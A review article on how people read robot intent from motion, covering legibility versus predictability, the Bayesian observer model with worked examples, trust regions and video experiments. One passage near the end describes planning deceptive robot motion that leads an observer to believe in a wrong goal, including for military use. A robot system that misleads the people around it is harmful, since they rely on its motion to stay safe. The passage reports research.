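# Expressive robot behaviour and whether people read machine intent correctly

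## What it means to read a robot's intent

Robots that share space with people show what they are about to do by how they move and hold themselves, by where they point a head or camera, and sometimes by lights, sounds or speech. People draw conclusions from these cues, whether or not an engineer meant them to. Research on expressive robot behaviour, a branch of human-robot interaction, studies when those conclusions are correct and when they lead people to expect more of a robot than it can do.

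Passing a robot in a corridor raises most of the problems of reading its intent. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) used room dividers to build a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. People walked along it while a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with a thin mast and a single arm, came the other way at up to 0.33 metres a second. If both set off from the ends at their usual speeds, they meet after about four seconds. In that time the walker has to work out which side the robot will take and whether it will slow down or give way. She would also like to know whether it has detected her. Its final destination hardly matters to her unless it is about to turn off through a door.

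People read another person's intent from gaze, body orientation and small shifts of path. A robot gives them fewer cues. They can see its base drift to one side, its heading and its changes of speed, and perhaps which way a camera points. Some robots add an indicator light or a spoken phrase. People also use what they already know, such as the local habit of keeping to one side. When the robot's intent is still unclear, they hesitate or give way unnecessarily.

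### Signals, legibility and predictability

Expressive behaviour is any motion, posture, gaze, sound or light that people read as showing a robot's intention, state or attitude, whether or not anyone designed it to. The signals can be implicit, carried by the way the robot moves or holds itself, or explicit, sent through a dedicated channel such as text, speech or an indicator light. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds on Spot, a four-legged robot. To announce a left turn, Spot could lean left, or a display mounted on it could light up on that side or spell out the turn in words. A designer can leave out the display but not the implicit signals, because a moving robot always has some speed and posture, and people will read them.

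Legibility is the property of behaviour that lets an observer infer the robot's goal or next action quickly, confidently and correctly. Predictability is the degree to which behaviour matches what an observer expects once the goal is known. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish the two, although roboticists had long assumed that a robot moving as expected would also make its intentions clear. They use handwriting as a comparison. People take care to write legibly when someone else will read the page, but in a private diary they write out of habit and with little effort. Friends who know whose diary it is expect the scrawl, so it is predictable even though it is hard to read. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* adds that the same friends might be annoyed to get a letter written that way.

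If a robot hand reaches for a green object beside a red one, anyone who knows the goal would expect a straight reach, but for much of its length that reach fits either object. A reach that bends away from the red object reveals the goal early but looks odd to someone who already knew it. When only one goal could explain the movement, the expected motion is also legible.

The corridor is such a case, at least if the robot needs to convey its destination. Goyal and colleagues point out that the efficient path towards one end cannot be mistaken for a path towards the other. Driving straight ahead is therefore both predictable and perfectly legible, but it is nearly useless to the walker, who wanted to know whether the robot would go left or right. Whether motion counts as legible depends on the question being asked, and so largely on who chose it.

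### What "intent" can mean for a machine

Researchers have not settled what a robot's "intent" means. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and found the term vague and inconsistently used. They counted 172 "intents" and sorted them by what the robot communicates: its coming motion, a bid for attention, its state, or an instruction to the person. Of these, 94 addressed people supervising a robot and only 23 addressed bystanders, who are people near a robot who neither operate it nor have any training in working with it, such as someone walking down a corridor.

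To judge whether somebody has read a robot correctly, it is more useful to sort readings by what in the machine would make them true. Five candidates come up often.

A robot's final destination is the easiest part of its intent to check. A conventional planner needs a target, so an engineer can compare the target's coordinates with a bystander's guess.

The robot's next action can also be checked, either by waiting to see what it does or by reading its current plan, though that plan may change. The robot in the corridor planned three seconds ahead and recomputed its plan twenty times a second, partly in response to the walker, so her own movement could make a correct reading wrong a moment later.

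Whether a robot has an intended passing side depends on its software. Goyal and colleagues ran five controllers on the same robot. One used a side that the experimenters had assigned at random, and two others chose a side and revised it as the walker moved. The remaining two had no side in their software and only steered towards the end of the corridor while avoiding collisions. With those two, the passing side is not settled until the encounter plays out, and the walker mostly determines it, though she may still feel that she read the robot's decision.

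Some robots also hold a belief about the user, meaning a probability for each thing the user might want. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person with a motor impairment steers by joystick with help from software. A tissue and a cup stand close together on the table. The arm has no goal of its own; it estimates from the joystick movements which object the user wants, and she needs to read that estimate from its motion. This intent is unusually easy to verify because it is a list of numbers. In this design, the robot takes more control only once the highest probability has passed a threshold and the arm is near enough to the object.

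The remaining sense of intent is inner attitude, which people attribute to robots when they call them hesitant, polite or pushy. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, researchers made 34 short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and asked people to rate its behaviour on a scale between a mechanical cause, such as calibration, and a mental one. Nothing in a robot's software settles which kind of explanation is right. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that a pause can reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. Replanning and faults can leave traces in a log, and caution may correspond to something in the software if the designers made the robot keep more distance when its sensors are uncertain, but none of this means the robot minds whether it hits anyone.

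Learned policies, which are neural networks trained on data to turn sensor input and instructions into robot actions, make it harder to check whether a bystander has read a robot's intent correctly. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) presents a policy that receives an explicit goal state along with the robot's current state, so researchers can look up its goal. A policy that receives camera images and an instruction like "tidy the table" may not contain an explicit goal, in which case researchers can compare the bystander's guess only with the instruction and with what the robot ends up doing.

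### Why people see goals in motion

People see purpose even without evidence of a mind. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* describes a much-repeated experiment in which viewers watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around near a rectangle with an opening. When asked to describe the film, most viewers told a connected story about human beings.

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, ask what this habit is for and how it works. They distinguish action-to-goal inference from goal-to-action inference. In the first, an observer sees someone busy with a coffee machine and expects a cup of coffee. In the second, the observer knows that someone wants coffee and expects water, heat and a filter. Dragan and Srinivasa based their two definitions on this distinction, with legible motion supporting action-to-goal inference and predictable motion supporting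 goal-to-action inference.

Neither inference has a unique solution. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, or cool the cup down. Csibra and Gergely compare this to vision, where endless arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image on the retina, and the brain uses assumptions, such as that light comes from above, to choose among them. They discuss three ways an observer can similarly narrow down the goal of an action. She can remember what the action usually leads to, or imagine what she would want if she were doing it. She can also apply the principle of rational action, which takes the goal to be whatever outcome the movement would bring about efficiently, given the situation's obstacles and limits.

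A person meeting a robot for the first time probably has to rely on the assumption that it acts efficiently. They have little relevant memory to draw on, and putting themselves in the robot's place depends on its body being something like theirs. With experience, they will also learn associations, such as that this model always beeps before it reverses.

Infants already assume that actions are efficient and aimed at goals. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, by nine months at the latest they interpret an animated ball as trying to reach another ball if it jumps over a barrier that is actually in its way. The same review cites a study in which six- to eight-month-olds looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at one no human arm could perform, which suggests that wasted effort surprised them more than a physically impossible movement.

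Infants also attribute goals to robots. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies, including one in which infants of six and a half months identified the goal of a moving humanoid robot and were sensitive to whether it took the most efficient path. They did not do this for a featureless box. A human-like body is not essential, though. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* found that infants of the same age did attribute a goal to a moving box when it slightly varied its approach to the target. *Infants' Prediction of Humanoid Robot's Goal-Directed Action* (Manzi, 2022) found that by 17 months, children look ahead to the target of a humanoid's reach just as they do for a person's.

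The evidence is thinner for anything subtler than reaching and approaching. In the studies that Flatebø and colleagues collected, twelve-month-olds followed a robot's gaze but did not expect to find an object where it was looking, though they did when a human was looking. There are few studies, and most of the robots had heads, arms and eyes. Still, some of the triggers for seeing intent are very simple. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) report in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* that infants attend from birth to things that start moving from rest or suddenly change speed. Delivery robots do both throughout the day.

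Recognising a goal also requires less than recognising a mind. Csibra's *Action understanding in infancy* argues that infants can attribute goals to actions without understanding desires. An adult who says a robot "wants" to get past may likewise mean only that getting past is the goal of its movement, and can be right about that.

Csibra and Gergely warn that the principle gives wrong answers when the observer knows too little about the limits of the actor or the situation, and people know very little about the limits of robots. A wheeled base that cannot step sideways may swing wide to get round a corner and look as though it is making room. A robot that slows down near people because of a speed limit can seem polite. The assumption that actors save effort is also less reliable for machines. Liu and colleagues include a penalty for exertion in their model of the human user but leave it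 out for the robot arm, reasoning that robots do not get tired.

### Being right, being sure and relying on the robot

Suppose a pedestrian believes a robot will pass on her left. Accuracy is whether she is correct, confidence is how sure she is, and reliance is whether she acts on the belief by keeping her pace and moving right. Studies often merge the three.

The definition of legibility combines confidence and correctness, and some questionnaires do too. Goyal and colleagues asked walkers whether they had been able to tell quickly and accurately where the robot intended to go, which left the walkers to judge their own accuracy. Their answers did not differ significantly between controllers, although their walking did. Cohen and colleagues asked separately for a prediction, a confidence rating and a trust rating, which is better practice. Viewers of a robot that gave no signal were right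 about 14% of the time but still rated their confidence at roughly 4.7 out of 7.

A trust rating records what people say about a robot, often one they have only seen on a screen, which can differ from whether they rely on it. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated a visibly faulty home robot as less trustworthy but still carried out its irreversible requests. They conclude that people's behaviour is better evidence than their ratings.

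Trust in a robot is calibrated when people's reliance on it matches what it can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is reliance beyond what its abilities justify. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also describes undertrust, in which people rely too little on a capable robot. Someone who has watched an arm grasp cups reliably may overtrust it by assuming that it will also hand one over safely, which is a different skill. Predicting a robot's movements correctly does not prevent overtrust. A pedestrian can predict a robot's path exactly and still wrongly assume that it has detected her.

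A person can read a robot's intent rightly or wrongly, and can be sure or unsure of that reading. A walker who is right and sure keeps her pace, and she and the robot pass each other. If she is right but unsure, she slows down or steps aside needlessly. Similarly, a user of Liu and colleagues' robot arm who is right but unsure keeps pushing the joystick after the robot has settled on the correct object. A walker who is wrong and unsure also loses time, but she keeps watching and leaves room, so she can still correct her reading when the robot next moves.

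Misreading a robot's intent is more dangerous when the person is confident in her reading. She stops looking for further evidence, commits to the side the robot is also taking, and discovers the mistake when there is little distance left to correct it. Pagliarani and colleagues see a similar asymmetry in how people judge a robot's abilities. Underestimating them leaves useful capabilities unused, while overestimating them can end in contact the person did not anticipate.

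The harm from misreading a robot's intent depends on the robot. If it brakes whenever somebody comes close, most misreadings will do no harm, and a person may never learn that she made one. She then has every reason to be more confident the next time, when the sensors may not detect her.

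## The mathematical model of an observer who infers a robot's goal

To plan a legible movement, a robot's software has to predict which goal a person watching the robot will infer. It does this with an observer model, which takes the part of the movement the person has seen and returns a probability for each goal the robot might have. Many later studies build on the model that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Dragan and Srinivasa derive it in full in a longer 2014 paper.

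The model quantifies the principle of rational action by treating a movement that would waste effort on the way to a goal as evidence against that goal.

### From an expected cost to a probability

The derivation starts with a cost function, C, which gives every possible path a number that is lower the more efficient the path looks to the observer. C describes what she expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's own software minimises. Dragan and Srinivasa use squared speed, added up over the whole movement, so a straight line at constant speed has the lowest C. Path length also favours the straight line and is easier to calculate by hand. For any choice of C, the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

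Now suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start S to its present position Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should assign to each goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable she thought G was before the robot moved. If she has no earlier information, all goals get the same prior. The prior can also reflect her opinion of the robot's abilities. For example, if she thinks the arm is too weak to lift the full bottle, she gives that bottle a low prior. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable this movement would be if G were the goal.

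To find the likelihood, Dragan and Srinivasa consider all the paths from S to G and ask what share of the total probability belongs to those that begin with the movement already seen. This requires a probability for whole paths, and here they make the exponential assumption:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The observer considers the lowest-cost path most probable, but still finds a path with a slightly higher cost plausible. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. This assumption comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to what is known about the costs.

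Adding up the probabilities of every way the robot might continue is still hard. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the part already seen separates from the rest. Laplace's method then replaces all the possible continuations with the cheapest one, multiplied by a constant. If C is quadratic, as squared speed is, the constant is the same everywhere and drops out. For other costs the result is an approximation. With V(Q, G) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the probability of a goal becomes:

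P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G)) × P(G)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first exponential measures the efficiency of the best trip to G that includes what the robot has already done, and the second measures the efficiency of the best trip from the start. Their ratio gets smaller as the movement so far becomes more of a detour on the way to G. Dividing by the second exponential also keeps a goal from getting a higher probability just because it is close.

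The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. The observer's belief therefore depends on the robot's current position, not on how it got there. This cancellation makes the model quick to compute, but it also removes the only term that measures how strangely the robot has behaved.

### A worked example with two goals

In an invented example, a robot starts at (0, 0) and is going to goal B at (3, 4). Another possible goal, A, is at (−3, 4), and both are 5 units from the start. The observer expects the robot to keep its path short and at first gives each goal a probability of 0.5.

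If the robot moves one unit straight towards B, it is 4 units from B and 4.82 from A. A trip to B by this route is 5 units long, which is the shortest possible. A trip to A would be 5.82 units, which is 0.82 longer than the shortest route. The likelihoods are 1 for B and exp(−0.82), or 0.44, for A. The observer's belief in B is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.44), or 0.69.

If the robot moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0), the whole trip is 5.47 units long to B and 6.66 to A. The likelihood of the movement falls to 0.62 for B and 0.19 for A. Because it falls much further for A, the observer's belief in B is 0.77.

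Predictable motion maximises the likelihood, P(path | B), which is highest for the straight path. Legible motion maximises the posterior, P(B | path), which also depends on how badly the path fits A. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a path can raise the posterior by being more probable under the true goal or less probable under the others. The sideways step lowers the path's probability under B, but lowers its probability under A by more.

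Goyal and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the two kinds of motion coincide when the efficient path to the true goal is already very improbable under every other goal. Suppose A is at (−3, −4), directly opposite B. A one-unit step straight towards B then gives a belief of 0.88 that B is the goal, and no other step of that length gives a higher belief. The corridor robot whose only candidate goals are the two ends is in the same situation.

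The legible and predictable paths can also coincide because the robot has no room to exaggerate. Suppose A is back at (−3, 4) and the robot is heading for a third goal at (0, 5). After the robot moves one unit straight ahead, the observer gives this middle goal a probability of only 0.39, up from a third, and after three units, 0.62. Leaning to either side would make one of the neighbouring goals look more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa find that the most legible path to a middle goal is the predictable one, so motion alone cannot make the goal clear early on.

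### The legibility score and exaggeration

A planner needs one number for the whole movement. Dragan and Srinivasa take the probability of the true goal at each moment t and average it over the duration T, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

The score gives the most weight to the first instant and none to the last, since learning the goal on arrival doesn't help the observer. It lies between 0 and 1, although Yammanuru and colleagues note that it can reach 1 only if there is just one possible goal. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a crowded table but poor on an empty one, so scores are useful mainly for comparing paths in the same scene.

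To generate a legible movement, the planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts it in whatever direction raises the score. In a scene like the example, the path bends away from A before it turns towards B. Animators call this exaggeration and use it to make a character's intentions clear. In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that the exaggeration comes from the formula alone and that nobody programmed it into the robot.

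Goals that are closer together require a larger bend in the path, and changing the weighting f(t) moves the bend earlier or later. The search can also stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so different starting paths can produce different results.

In the example, the gains from exaggeration shrink quickly. The table compares a robot that heads straight for B with one that first goes sideways for the same distance. The last two columns assume that the second robot then drives straight to B at constant speed.

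| Distance travelled | Belief in B, going straight | Belief in B, going sideways | Total path with the detour | Legibility score with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.69 | 0.77 | 5.47 | 0.81 |
| 2 units | 0.86 | 0.91 | 6.12 | 0.83 |
| 3 units | 0.955 | 0.961 | 7.00 | 0.85 |

The one-unit detour makes the trip 9% longer and gives the observer noticeably better information early on. The three-unit detour makes it 40% longer, and by then a robot going straight would have convinced her almost as well. The score still rises, from 0.77 for the straight path to 0.85, partly because it averages over the whole trip and the ambiguous opening is a smaller share of a longer trip.

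### The trust region

The score gives the planner no stopping point. Dragan and Srinivasa prove this for their squared-speed cost function with two goals. Moving any point on the path further from the wrong goal raises the score, and the improvement disappears only at infinity. An optimiser left running will therefore produce increasingly strange motion. Yammanuru and colleagues show this with a different optimiser, whose paths are increasingly extreme after 80, 480, 700 and 1,000 iterations.

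People don't follow a robot's reasoning that far. At some point they suspect a fault, or a goal they hadn't thought of. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore added a trust region, which limits how far a legible motion may depart from the expected one:

C(path) ≤ β

In the example, β = 5.5 would allow the one-unit detour and rule out the longer ones. When the path's cost reaches β, the planner can still reshape the path as long as the cost does not exceed that limit.

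The mathematics does not determine the value of β, so researchers have to test with people to find the point beyond which more exaggeration no longer makes the goal clearer. A value that suits one scene may not suit another, and Dragan and Srinivasa list choosing β as an unsolved problem. They suggest learning it from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

Other planners penalise exaggeration instead of capping it. Goyal and colleagues add a legibility term to the objective function that their corridor robot already minimises for safety and efficiency. Whenever it replans, the robot compares 250 possible motions, each ten steps long, and the weight on legibility falls from 0.67 at the first step to 0.07 at the last. This lets the robot trade clarity against progress continuously, but doesn't guarantee that its motion will stay within what people expect.

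### An observer who is not paying full attention

The model so far assumes that the observer notices every centimetre of the movement. Goyal and colleagues allow for distraction by dividing all costs by a parameter λ. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of whichever goal has the lowest cost. As λ grows, her probabilities for the goals become more equal, until they are all the same and she learns nothing from the robot's motion.

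With λ = 2, the observer's belief is 0.60 instead of 0.69 after the robot moves one unit straight towards B, and 0.64 instead of 0.77 after it moves one unit sideways. To raise her belief back to 0.77, the robot would have to move about 2.1 units sideways, for a total path of 6.2, which would exceed a trust region of 5.5.

Doubling λ has the same effect in this example as shrinking the whole scene to half its size. This matches Dragan and Srinivasa's observation that a robot has to exaggerate more when its goals are near, because going to the wrong one would take little extra distance or time. λ therefore both describes the person's attention and converts metres or seconds into strength of evidence. Unless researchers fit λ to real observers, a probability of 0.77 in the software need not correspond to any particular degree of confidence in a person.

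A single λ also models distraction crudely. It describes someone who sees the entire movement but draws weak conclusions from it, whereas a pedestrian who looks at her phone for two seconds misses that part of the movement completely and may read the rest perfectly well. Goyal and colleagues leave it to future work to build robots that adjust λ to the situation.

### What the observer can see

A different extension is needed when the observer misses part of the movement. The original model assumes that she knows the robot's exact position in three dimensions. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, replace this position with the flat image she sees. They project the path and the goals onto her plane of view, as a camera would, and compute the cost of the projected path. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

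The change can reverse which movements are helpful. Suppose the observer in the example sits far to the right with her eyes at table height, looking along the line from B to A. The goals then appear in the same place, and the sideways step that was informative from above is nearly invisible. If she sits a little higher, the farther goal appears slightly above the nearer one. In such a case with two bottles, Nikolaidis and colleagues show that the planner makes the robot exaggerate its movement upwards to indicate the farther bottle. The path is clearer from the side and less clear from above, at the same cost. However, several viewers in their tests thought the robot was changing goals when it came back down.

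The model also covers a robot that passes behind something. While the robot is hidden, the observer knows how much time has passed, so the model spreads her belief over the places it could have reached. Her belief in the correct goal can keep rising, but more slowly than if she could see the robot. Once it reappears, only its current position matters, not the path it took while hidden, so exaggerating out of sight is useless. The planner therefore sends the robot straight through the hidden area, and the efficiency gained there allows a larger bend where she can see it.

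In *Legibot* (2024), a service robot delivers items to one of several people in a room, who may face different ways. Each person is both an observer and a possible destination. The planner uses everyone's position and heading, and counts legibility only within an observer's field of view.

### Passing side as the intent

The symbol G can also stand for something other than a destination. Goyal and colleagues use it for the side on which the robot passes in the corridor. They place two artificial goals to the left and right of the corridor's end and apply the same formula with almost no change. If A and B in the example were such goals, the sideways step would be an early move to the right.

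Choosing the true goal is then a problem, because the pedestrian may want the same side. One of their controllers solves this by having the robot infer the pedestrian's goal. It estimates from her path which side she is heading for, and the robot takes the side she is less likely to use. Another, called Social Momentum, uses no artificial goals. It computes the angular momentum of the robot and the pedestrian around each other. The sign gives the passing side and the size indicates how settled that side is, so the robot can reinforce whichever side is emerging.

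Both approaches drop Dragan and Srinivasa's assumption that the goal stays fixed and the observer only watches. In a corridor, the observer's belief changes her path, which changes the robot's goal. Liu and colleagues change the meaning of G in another way. For their joystick-controlled arm, G is the user's goal, and the amount of control the arm takes over shows the software's level of confidence.

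### Plans made of separate steps

A robot that assembles one of four kits may gain little from changing its path to show which kit it is building, but it can show this by choosing which part to fetch first. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of terms from automated planning, defines a legible plan as one whose visible steps are compatible with as few goals as possible. This definition counts the remaining goals but does not weigh them by probability.

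Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, return to a probabilistic model. For each goal, they divide the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it by the lowest cost of one that also contains the actions seen so far. If the best plan takes ten steps and the best one that includes those actions takes twelve, the ratio is 0.83. They convert these ratios into probabilities with an exponential, as in the model for motion. They then score every opening portion of the plan by how close the observer's beliefs are to certainty about the true goal, and average the scores. The average can be weighted towards early steps, but in their tests they weighted all steps equally.

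Their software generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal and picks the most legible, after subtracting a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the chosen plans in blocks-world, a standard problem about restacking blocks, were 6.2 times as long as the shortest plans and 2.4 times as legible by the model's own measure. In logistics, a delivery problem, they were 3.2 times as long and 3.1 times as legible. Certain loops of actions kept raising the score, much as an ever-wider curve does for motion. With a small penalty, the logistics plans were 43% more legible and only 17% longer than the shortest ones. A penalty ten times larger removed nearly all the gain. In another problem, about detecting intrusions, no plan was more legible than the shortest one when the observer saw every step.

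Persiani and Hellström also separate what the robot knows from what the observer knows. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that her map doesn't show. If it takes the most efficient route around them, she may think it is going to another room. The planner therefore uses her map to compute legibility and the robot's own map to compute efficiency. It chooses a less efficient route across obstacles because that route indicates the correct room more clearly.

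An observer may also miss some steps. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) deals with this in grids and mazes, including one where the observer can see only three cells.

### Several observers and deceptive motion

When several people watch from different places, there may be no path that is best for all of them. Yammanuru and colleagues assign each observer a visible region and calculate her legibility score from the part of the path inside it. The planner then maximises the weighted sum of the scores.

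In one simulation, the observer could see only a rectangle between the start and the goals. The path most legible to someone with a full view curved around this rectangle and scored 0.33, while a straight line passed through it and scored 0.44. Planning for an observer who sees everything can therefore make a robot's path less legible than a plain straight line when the real observer's view is limited. Planning for the observer's actual view scored 0.45, hardly better than the straight line, because staying in her sight meant moving partly towards the wrong goals.

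The weights can also be negative. Yammanuru and colleagues use negative weights for observers from whom the robot should hide its goal, for instance in games or military operations. The same observer model can be used to predict which motions make a goal clear and which obscure it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, had already used it this way, minimising the probability of the true goal instead of maximising it. With two goals, this means moving convincingly towards the wrong one. In the example, a robot bound for B could first go one unit to the left. The observer's belief in B would drop to 0.23, and the whole trip would be 6.66 units long.

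They also derive a path that switches between the goals and one that keeps both equally likely for as long as possible. The path towards a decoy deceives most, because it leaves the observer confident in the wrong goal. A robot can also use the same calculation to check whether its ordinary motion is about to mislead someone by accident.

### Where the model can fail

The derivation depends on C, and people differ in what they expect a robot to minimise. Dragan and Srinivasa discovered this with HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. The reach meant to be predictable was no closer to what people expected than the one meant to be legible. When they asked five people how HERB would reach for a bottle, each expected a different movement. One person thought its hand was so large that it would knock over the object next to the bottle, and another expected it to be more careful than a human. A third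 expected it to move one joint at a time.

Differences like these change what counts as exaggeration. Suppose an observer of the robot in the example expects it to move along one axis at a time. To her, going 3 units across and then 4 units up is as efficient as any route to B. This 7-unit path, a 40% detour when judged by path length, is perfectly predictable to her, and moving one unit sideways raises her belief in B to 0.88. A planner that assumed she judged efficiency by path length would get both its score and its trust region wrong.

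One remedy is to learn the cost function from movements that the observer demonstrates. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns an observer model from data, whereas earlier planners relied on hand-made ones. Dragan and Srinivasa also tried familiarising people with the robot's motion so that their expectations would match its cost function, with limited success. Even with the right cost function, V can be difficult to calculate for an arm with many joints among obstacles, and the planner needs it for every goal.

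Another weakness is that the model assumes the robot is pursuing one of the listed goals. Z makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 1, however odd the movement. If the robot in the example drove 100 units to the right, twenty times its original distance from B, the model would put the observer's belief in B at 0.998. A real observer would assume that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else, and she might be right. *Explicability?* points out that the set of goals an observer considers may not contain the robot's real one.

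A rough calculation shows how much this omission matters. Suppose the example includes a third hypothesis, "the robot is doing something else", with the same prior as each goal and a fixed likelihood of 0.1 whatever the robot does. After one unit, going sideways still beats going straight, with a belief in B of 0.68 against 0.65. After three units, the sideways robot is at 0.56 and the straight one at 0.87, so the long detour does worse even without a trust region. The value of 0.1 is arbitrary, but any fixed value above zero will eventually penalise a path that keeps getting longer. Dragan and Srinivasa say that their trust region keeps the planner away from motions for which the model is wrong, but does not correct the model.

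Legible motion can also take a robot closer to obstacles. If the observer expects the robot to keep its distance from them, C includes a penalty for coming near. Dragan and Srinivasa ran their planner with such a cost on a scene with an obstacle and two goals. The legible path passed much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one, because passing close was the clearest way to indicate the correct goal in that scene. The trust region limits this only indirectly, because it caps the total cost, and a near miss can account for much of what the cap allows. A robot that moves legibly among people therefore needs a separate minimum clearance that legibility cannot override. The planner for deceptive motion has a constraint of this kind, which keeps its obstacle penalty below a set threshold.

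## Video experiments on what watchers predict

The observer model predicts what a person will conclude from part of a movement. The simplest way to check the prediction is to show people a video of the robot and ask them what it is about to do. In some experiments, viewers stop the video as soon as they think they know, so researchers can record both the guess and how long it took. In others, researchers cut the clip before the robot reaches its target and ask for a guess. Video lets hundreds of people judge the same movement, and researchers can change one thing about it, such as the curve of a reach, while keeping the rest fixed.

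### The first tests of legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa ran the original tests on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For the first, they recruited 432 people and made videos of three characters: a dot moving across a plane (the "point robot"), the two-armed robot HERB, and a human. Each character reached for one of two objects close together, once along a path their formulas rated more predictable and once along a path rated more legible. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not follow the eyes, and they gave HERB the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both reaches.

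Some viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. These viewers averaged 6.75 on the legible reaches and 5.73 on the predictable ones, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the reaches was statistically significant but small, with the type of reach accounting for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference may have been small partly because HERB's two reaches were similarly legible, scoring 0.67 and 0.63 by the formula.

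Other viewers drew the path they expected, watched the reach, and rated how well the two matched. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB, whose viewers had drawn both straight lines and paths that bent much like the legible one.

The legible reach also helped less when a human performed it. Viewers' answers were usually right but came later. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that they hesitate when it looks slightly odd. If so, a robot with a very human-like arm may have less room to exaggerate its movements than one with a less human-like arm.

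### How much exaggeration is too much

Their second test varied the size of the trust region, using seven versions of the dot's path that ranged from a straight line to an extreme swerve. They slowed the videos to 28 seconds and showed each person one version, and 297 people gave usable answers. Legibility rose with exaggeration until it peaked at an intermediate limit, β = 40 on a scale that went up to 320. This time the version people saw accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores.

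Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall beyond the peak, but it did not fall significantly. They found that viewers of the most exaggerated video either stopped it to answer almost at once or waited until the end. Anyone who guessed correctly at the first swerve scored highly, so the score could not measure any confusion that the rest of the path might have caused.

They therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence and rate how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at β = 40 than for the straight line or the extreme swerve. People who saw the extreme swerve were also much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the observer model does not include.

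The evidence for an upper limit on exaggeration comes mainly from a follow-up in which about 30 people per version watched a dot move toward one of two goals. It supports having a trust region, but a designer can't reuse the value of 40 for a real arm on a crowded table.

### When a straight reach does as well

The evidence for exaggerated curves is more mixed than later papers suggest, as they tend to treat the benefit of legible motion as settled. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), for example, describes earlier work as having verified that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better.

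In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people watch a real Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, reach for coloured cups. Fifteen cups stood in a row, ten of them possible targets. As in a video study, people only watched the robot, and they kept turning a pointer towards the cup they thought its hand was going to. Each person saw 150 reaches, each lasting eight seconds. People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand travelled in a straight line and pointed at the target all the way. They were next quickest when the hand followed an exaggerated curve while also pointing at the target. The path that changed the joint angles least, which is a natural choice for a planner, was the hardest to read early on.

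The ranking surprised Zhao and colleagues, who suggest that a curve confuses people when there are many targets. The observer model would predict this for any cup with neighbours on both sides. Despite the ranking, the straight and curved reaches never differed significantly in pairwise tests, so the experiment shows only that a straight reach did as well as a curved one. When the hand moved along the same straight line, people found the right cup significantly faster if the hand pointed at it than if the hand pointed down at the table.

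In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first studied human reaching. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles while the experimenter ignored them, and again while he watched and they tried to make their target clear through movement alone. When they tried to communicate, their reaches took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. Their hands also reached their widest opening earlier in the movement, and many people changed their grip, for instance by taking the farther bottle from the top. Few reached in a wide arc, and those who did mostly did so when one bottle partly blocked the other.

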